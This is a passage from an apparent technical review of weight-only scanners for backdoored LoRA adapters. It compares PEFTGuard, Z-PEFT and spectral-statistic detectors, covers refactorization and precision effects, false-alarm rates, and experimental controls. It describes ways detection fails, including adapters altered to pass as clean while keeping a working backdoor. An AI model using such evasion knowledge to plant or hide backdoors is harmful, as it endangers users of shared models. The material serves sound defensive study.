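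It is therefore better to store copies made with rotations or a general M in 32-bit. This works even if the original file is in bfloat16, because 32-bit can represent every bfloat16 number exactly. Copies made by reordering, sign flips or multiplication by powers of two can stay in the original format. They have no rounding error unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format, so their tolerance is zero. The table uses 1024 instead of 1000 because 1024 is a power of two. Float16 loses precision below about 0.00006, so dividing small weights by 1024 can lose digits, and a smaller power of two is safer.

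The acceptable change in score depends on how far apart the scanner's clean and backdoored scores are. The norm of an update and each of its singular values can change by at most the norm of the error. Lelle's best statistic, the standard deviation of update sizes across modules, was at most 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for clean adapters and at least 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ for the main group of backdoored ones. Increasing every norm by 1% would raise the highest clean score above the lowest score in that backdoored group. Random rounding errors mostly cancel in a norm, so bfloat16 storage alone probably would not cause such an increase, but an ill-conditioned M could. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a gap of 0.50 to 0.78 between clean and backdoored test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, so much larger errors should not change their verdicts.

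### Telling rounding from real dependence

Repeating the test at higher precision usually shows why a score changed. Going from bfloat16 to 32-bit makes u 65,536 times smaller. Score changes caused by ordinary rounding should shrink by roughly the same factor, whereas those caused by a real dependence on the factorization barely shrink. Jumps caused by near-ties between singular values become rarer, but those that remain are just as large. An exact tie, as in the running example, can cause a jump at any precision.

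Adding random noise gives a second check. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) used this method to study training. It compared a model with two copies, one with rotated query and key factors and one with random noise of about 10⁻⁷ added. At the first step under the Adam optimizer, the rotated copy moved away from the original about 10,000 times as much as the noisy copy did, which is too large a difference for rounding to explain.

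The auditor can add noise to a copy of the original factors until the update's error is as large as the refactorized copy's error from step 3. If the noisy and refactorized copies change the scanner's score by similar amounts, rounding is the likely cause. If only the refactorized copy changes it, the scanner probably depends on the factorization.

A third option is to multiply out the rounded copy in 64-bit arithmetic, split the result into balanced factors and score those too. The two files then have the same update, including any rounding error, so a difference in score must come from the factorization or from the scanner's own arithmetic.

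### Converting every upload on receipt

A hub could instead convert each adapter to balanced factors on arrival, folding in the scaling constant and removing empty channels. Every later program would then read the same standard form, apart from differences in sign and ties between singular values. This would also make it easier to recognize a refactorized copy of an adapter that the hub had already removed. The hub would have to compare the updates within a tolerance, because rounding can give two converted files different hashes.

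Converting adapters to balanced form does not fix a scanner that was trained on raw factors. For example, the log-ratio of ‖B‖ to ‖A‖ is zero in every balanced module, so it can no longer distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones. The developers would have to convert the training adapters too and refit the scanner.

Replacing the original file also destroys information. The raw factors contain traces of the initialization, the optimizer and the learning rates, which could help an investigator link two uploads to the same author. The publisher's signature and hash apply to the original bytes, so neither would match the converted file. The hub could sign the converted file, but users would then have to trust the hub's conversion. Saving the converted file in bfloat16 would also round the weights again.

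Rewriting an adapter's factors can also change the result of resumed training. Singh shows that reordered and sign-flipped copies stay equivalent under Adam, but rotated copies do not. In his transformer experiment, models that started as rotated copies of each other ended with query-key products that differed by 56%. Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each stored number, and no general rule can convert these averages to match rotated factors. Singh found that rotated copies do stay equivalent under gradient descent and several other optimizers, but balancing usually rescales the factors as well, which changes even plain gradient descent.

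A hub can avoid these losses by keeping the original file for download and computing the standard form only for scanning. The QR method is fast enough that the hub gains little from replacing the file.

### Equal updates and equal behaviour

All these tests use copies with equal updates. Two adapters with different updates can also behave identically, and a scanner that passes every test may still score those adapters differently.

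One reason is that a transformer has symmetries between modules. Kim points out that attention scores depend on the query and key projections only through their product, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change any output. The value and output projections have a similar symmetry, as do two of the matrices in many feed-forward layers. An adapter that made such a change would alter the updates of two modules at once. A low-rank adapter can do this only to a limited extent, because rescaling a whole attention head generally takes an update whose rank equals the head's width, which is 128 in Llama-2-7B.

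The base model can differ too. Kim notes that some compression tools rescale adjacent layers without changing what the model computes. An adapter trained on a rescaled base may need different updates to have the same effect as one trained on the original.

Two updates can also differ only on inputs that never occur. Suppose the second input to the module in the running example is always zero. The second column of the update then has no effect, so the original behaves the same as the damaged bfloat16 copy with rows (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A scanner that reads only the adapter cannot detect this, because the inputs to a module depend on the base model and on what people type.

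Equal updates guarantee equal behaviour only in exact arithmetic. A 32-bit file can store the shear with s = 1000 exactly, but many programs run models in bfloat16. For the input (1, 1, 1), A′ should produce −998 and 1, but bfloat16 rounds −998 to −1000. It also rounds the entries 1001 and 999 in B′ to 1000, so the module adds (0, 0, 0) instead of (3, 1, 0). To find out whether such a copy still has its backdoor, an auditor must run it at the precision users will use.

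## Measuring how well invariant scanners detect backdoors

Invariance alone does not make a scanner accurate, and published detection results vary widely, even for the same method. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) reported 97% accuracy, and its April revision, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reported 100%. In August, Pitzalis and colleagues tested a version of the method on other adapters and found it no better than guessing.

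The table gives the best-known result for each detector. All five compute their features from the product BA, so refactorization does not change their scores.

| Detector | Numbers it reads per adapter | Test adapters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | About 1.07 billion: every entry of the query and value updates | Usually 50 clean, 50 backdoored | AUROC 0.984 to 1.000 |
| Five statistics (February) | 5, from one layer | 50 clean, 50 backdoored | 97% accuracy |
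| Twenty statistics (April) | 20, from one layer | 50 clean, 50 backdoored for each of three base models | 100% accuracy |
| Spread of update sizes | 1, from 196 modules | 4 clean, 30 backdoored | AUROC 1.000 |
| Z-PEFT | About 49,000, from every attention head | Adapters of kinds seen in training | AUROC 0.999 |

In all these tests, the adapters resembled the ones that the developers had used to build the detector.

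### PEFTGuard and PADBench

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters, to train and test PEFTGuard. It contains 7,400 backdoored adapters and 5,900 clean ones, covering nine base models and five training methods. Most settings have 250 backdoored and 250 clean adapters, and about four fifths of all the adapters change only the query and value projections. The researchers made each backdoored adapter by putting a trigger in 5% of its training examples. On the news and film-review tasks, the backdoors worked on 93% to nearly 100% of triggered inputs and hardly affected accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

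PEFTGuard takes the multiplied-out updates as input, so refactorization does not affect the classifier. However, its formula leaves out the scaling constant α/r, so changing α and rescaling the factors to compensate does affect it. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole matrix, compresses the input before an ordinary network classifies it.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each setting, using 80% of the adapters for training and 20% for testing. Accuracy was 98% or higher in every setting. In one setting, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. When they replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages blocks of entries, accuracy fell to 50%, so the useful signal probably lies in fine patterns that averaging removes.

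PEFTGuard did much worse on attacks missing from its training set. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attacks on a news classifier and tested it on each of the others. The average AUROC over the 12 combinations was 0.815. In six of them, accuracy was exactly 50%, even though AUROC was as high as 0.849. PEFTGuard still ranked many backdoored adapters above clean ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack.

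Training on three attacks at once helped. Sun and colleagues also added a loss that pulls adapters of the same class together, and averaged the weights of three trained classifiers. On the fourth attack, this version had an AUROC of 0.922 to 0.993 and an accuracy of 90% to 95%.

### From five statistics to twenty

The February detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues adds the updates of the four attention projections in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B. It then computes the sum's largest singular value, norm, leading share, entropy and kurtosis, and compares each with its average over 400 clean adapters. Logistic regression combines the results, with kurtosis and the leading share together receiving about four fifths of the weight. On the test set, the detector caught 48 of 50 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged one of 50 clean ones. Because the test set had so few clean adapters, the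 true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

It is unclear where the February paper's 50 clean test adapters came from, because all 400 clean adapters in its benchmark belong to the reference set. A worked example also lists a largest singular value of 8.5, a leading share of 0.92 and a norm of 12.3 for one adapter. These figures are inconsistent, because the first two imply that the singular values add up to about 9.2, and the norm cannot exceed that sum.

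The April revision computes the same five statistics separately for each projection, giving 20 features. It fits a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly. No single feature did as well on all three families, and the norm alone was only slightly better than guessing. These results are good evidence for combining features, but with zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters, each detector's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

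A detector built for one model family may not work on another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters by their spectral statistics. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 between adapters of the same base model and −0.15 between adapters of different ones. The base model affected these statistics more than a backdoor did.

### Thirty backdoored adapters and four clean ones

Lelle tested the simplest detector on the most closely matched adapters. All 34 adapters in the main test used the same base model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the same task, rank, learning rate and number of steps. The backdoored adapters differed from the clean ones only in their random seeds and in having 15 to 24 poisoned training examples. Differences in learning rate or training method therefore cannot explain the result.

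For each adapter, Lelle computed 19 summary statistics from its 196 modules. The best was the standard deviation of the modules' update sizes, which was higher for every backdoored adapter than for any clean one. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would produce this separation about once in 46,000 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain it, even though Lelle tested 19 statistics.

The test provides very little evidence about false positives, however. Suppose a hub flags every adapter that scores above the highest of the four clean ones. A fifth clean adapter from the same training process is as likely as any of the other four to have the highest score, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of being flagged. Reducing that chance to 1% this way would take 99 clean adapters.

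Lelle repeated the test on two other base models:

| Statistic | Depends on the factorization? | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 backdoored) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 backdoored) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 backdoored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of update sizes | No | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average update size | No | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy of the spectrum | No | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
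| Average log(‖B‖/‖A‖) | Yes | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |

The norm ratio's scores come from adapters that nobody had refactorized, so they do not reflect its main weakness. Its spread across modules reached 0.875 on the smaller Qwen model. The Llama scores are also weak evidence because, with three adapters in each group, a useless statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other.

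On Qwen 7B, variation between random seeds obscured the effect of poisoning. Poisoning raised the average spread by about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the 1.5B model. Lelle's test phrases did better in a small test, correctly classifying all seven 7B adapters with the threshold from the 1.5B model. However, the list included phrases similar to the trigger.

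Lelle's results also conflict with the idea that a backdoor dominates an update. Measures of spectral concentration had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.64 on Qwen 1.5B. The difference in backdoors may explain part of the conflict. Lelle's changed one label to another, while the example from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues outputs a fixed word.

Lelle also ran a backdoored adapter on triggered messages and replaced the outputs of one type of module, in four consecutive layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. The backdoor originally worked on 73% of the messages. Replacing value-projection outputs never reduced this below 47%, but replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced it to 3%. The experiment compared only two adapters, but it suggests that a scanner limited to query and value projections could miss the part of the adapter that matters most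 to the backdoor.

### Z-PEFT and attacks missing from the training set

Z-PEFT, the detector of Pitzalis and colleagues, keeps much more of the update's structure than a detector that uses only a few statistics per adapter. For every attention head, it computes 16 spectral numbers for each of three matrices: the query update, the value update and their sum. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers. The classifier is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

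The main test used the four PADBench attacks on the news classifier. Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table also includes Sun and colleagues' own results for the version of PEFTGuard that averages three classifiers.

| Trigger missing from training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24 hours of training | PEFTGuard, three classifiers averaged | Five statistics |
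|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average AUROC | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT is the best weight-only detector, but its lead over PEFTGuard depends on the training limit. Each adapter takes up 4 GiB as PEFTGuard input, so the 850 training adapters would need about 3.3 TiB of memory, and the researchers had to load them from disk repeatedly. PEFTGuard completed almost three passes through the data in 24 hours, while Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes. Sun and colleagues' averaged version scored slightly higher than Z-PEFT, although the two groups may have divided the adapters differently. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is therefore similar accuracy with far less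 computation.

Z-PEFT also did well on most changes of rank and training method. On one attack that produces toxic text, its AUROC was at least 0.96 for every rank left out of its training data, from 8 to 2048. It scored 0.99 or higher when the training method left out was LoRA, QLoRA, DoRA or LoRA+.

Z-PEFT did poorly in two tests. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a mixture of tasks, attacks, ranks and training methods, then tested it on an attack called Alpaca, which uses a single odd word to trigger toxic text. AUROC fell to 0.635, even though the training mixture included a related attack. When they left AdaLoRA out of the training set, AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263. PEFTGuard had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters after training on ordinary LoRA.

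PEFTGuard's AUROC of zero on AdaLoRA means that its scores separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly, but in the opposite direction from LoRA. Reversing the scores would fix that test, but a hub could not know in advance which unfamiliar training methods need it. Low rank alone does not explain the reversal, because Z-PEFT transferred perfectly to LoRA+ adapters with the same rank of 8. Both research teams suspect that the cause is the way AdaLoRA adjusts rank during training.

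Invariance could not have prevented this failure, because two training methods can produce different updates for the same task, and an invariant feature should respond to such differences.

### How one method scored both 100% and near chance

The 100% and 0.468 results probably come from different detectors. Pitzalis and colleagues describe a baseline that adds the projections in layer 21 and computes five statistics, as in the February version. The April version keeps the projections separate and has 20 features. Adding two updates can mix or cancel patterns visible in each one, so we can't infer how the revised detector would have done from the five-feature detector's result.

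The adapters in the comparison also differed. Those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had rank 16 and updated all four attention projections, while the PADBench adapters had rank 256 and updated only the query and value projections. The February paper argues that high ranks spread a backdoor's signal over more channels, although the revision found little effect between ranks 8 and 32.

Layer choice may matter more. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters in different layers and combined four measures of how well the clean and backdoored ones could be separated. The combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for layer 21 but only 0.07 for layer 9. They call the layer they measured "the finetuned layer", which suggests that each adapter changed only one layer. If so, reading layer 21 would cover the whole adapter. PADBench adapters change all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B,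 so most of a backdoor could be outside layer 21.

The unfamiliar attack is probably not the main reason for the failure. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested the five-statistic detector on the same attack, its AUROC was only 0.452 for the rare word, 0.413 for the sentence structure and 0.640 for the biblical style. Z-PEFT scored about 1.00 in all three cases. The query and value updates therefore contained the useful signal, but five statistics from one layer did not capture it.

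Pitzalis and colleagues did not run the 20-feature version, and these PADBench adapters would supply only half of its inputs. A fair comparison would need adapters with all four projections in every layer, and results for both detectors on the same training and test sets.

### What else could separate the two groups

A detector can learn any consistent difference between its clean and backdoored training adapters. Learning rate, dataset size, rank and training method all affect the weight update itself, so they still influence features that are invariant to factorization.

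A threshold set at one LoRA rank can fail at another. Lelle's size statistic separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones at both rank 8 and rank 32, but the threshold from rank 16 missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all six adapters at rank 32. These measurements omit the scaling factor α/r. Lelle kept α at 16, so including the factor would double the rank-8 sizes and halve the rank-32 ones. The same threshold would then flag every adapter at rank 8 and none at rank 32. A hub therefore needs a threshold for each rank, or a statistic that accounts for rank.

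Some detectors may respond to poisoned training data even when the backdoor does not work. On Qwen 1.5B, adapters trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples all had a wider spread of update sizes than any clean adapter, but their triggers worked on at most 1.7% of test messages, no more often than on a clean adapter. PADBench's AdaLoRA backdoors worked only 11% of the time, but PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both detected them perfectly when their training data included AdaLoRA examples. A hub may want to know about failed backdoor attempts, but the same features might also react to ordinary labelling mistakes.

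PADBench's tests that hold out an attack do not fully address these problems, because all four attacks on the news classifier share the same 250 clean adapters. Holding out an attack tests the detector on a new kind of backdoor but not on a new kind of clean adapter, and a public hub has many of both.

A better experiment would train clean and backdoored adapters under the same range of conditions, with these controls:

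| Possible explanation for a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| Learning rate or training length | Use every combination of rate and length equally often in both groups |
| Dataset size | Give each clean adapter as many examples as its backdoored counterpart, including the extra ones |
| Rank | Match ranks across the groups and report false positives separately for each rank |
| Training method | Leave out one method at a time, with both its clean and backdoored adapters |
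| Random seed | Use the same seeds in both groups, and keep all adapters with a given seed in either the training or the test set |
| Wrong labels | Train clean adapters with the same number of wrong labels but no trigger |
| Learning any phrase-dependent rule | Train adapters that respond to a particular phrase in a harmless, documented way |

The last two controls are especially useful because they closely resemble backdoored adapters. If a scanner flags adapters trained on wrong labels, it may be detecting contradictory training examples. If it flags the harmless phrase-dependent adapters, it detects hidden rules but doesn't distinguish malicious ones from harmless ones. Such a scanner could still help a hub, as long as a reviewer knows what the flag means.

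The designer should also try to predict which adapters are backdoored from the training settings alone. If a classifier given only the rank, learning rate, dataset size and number of steps does better than guessing, the training settings of the backdoored and clean adapters do not match, and a good detection score on those adapters would be hard to interpret.

Matched pairs can also show whether a weak effect is real. On Qwen 7B, adapters trained from the same seed had similar spreads of update size across all the poison counts, while different seeds gave noticeably different values. Comparing each backdoored adapter with a clean one from the same seed would remove much of this variation. A hub cannot do this for a stranger's upload because it has no clean adapter from the same seed.

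### False alarms when backdoors are rare

More than half of the adapters in PADBench are backdoored, but on a public hub the share is probably far smaller. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 adapters has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 96% of them and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, as the February detector did. The share of flagged adapters that really have a backdoor is

0.96 × 0.001 / (0.96 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.046

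On a hub with 200,000 adapters, 200 of them backdoored, the scanner would correctly flag 192 and wrongly flag 3,996, so only about 1 flag in 22 would be right. Catching all 200 would hardly change this, because nearly all the flags come from clean adapters.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low, developers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. The tests by Lelle and by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used between 3 and 50 clean adapters per base model.

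A scanner with many false alarms can still save work. If a hub followed up each of the 4,188 flags with a 15-second test that runs the model, the tests would take about 17 hours on one graphics card. Testing every adapter on the hub would take five weeks. But the second test must be able to detect the backdoor, and the hub would still miss any backdoored adapter that the first scanner passed.

AUROC does not show how many backdoors a scanner catches at a particular false-positive rate. If clean and backdoored scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a scanner with an AUROC of 0.943, Z-PEFT's average on missing attacks, would catch roughly 57% of backdoored adapters at a false-positive rate of 2%. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on the shape of the score distributions.

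Z-PEFT's accuracy figures do not settle this question either, because the detector's threshold depends on the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If there are 50, the detector flags the 50 adapters with the highest scores. This is a reasonable way to compare rankings, but as Pitzalis and colleagues say, the figures do not represent accuracy in real use. A hub does not know how many uploads have backdoors and has to set its threshold before it sees them. A fixed threshold can perform badly, as it did for PEFTGuard, which was 50% accurate on some new attacks.

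The tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and by Pitzalis and colleagues also leave out attackers who know how the detector works and alter their adapters to evade it. Sun and colleagues did test PEFTGuard on deliberately altered adapters. Some passed as clean while their backdoors still worked, but the alterations that always evaded detection also made the backdoors much less reliable.
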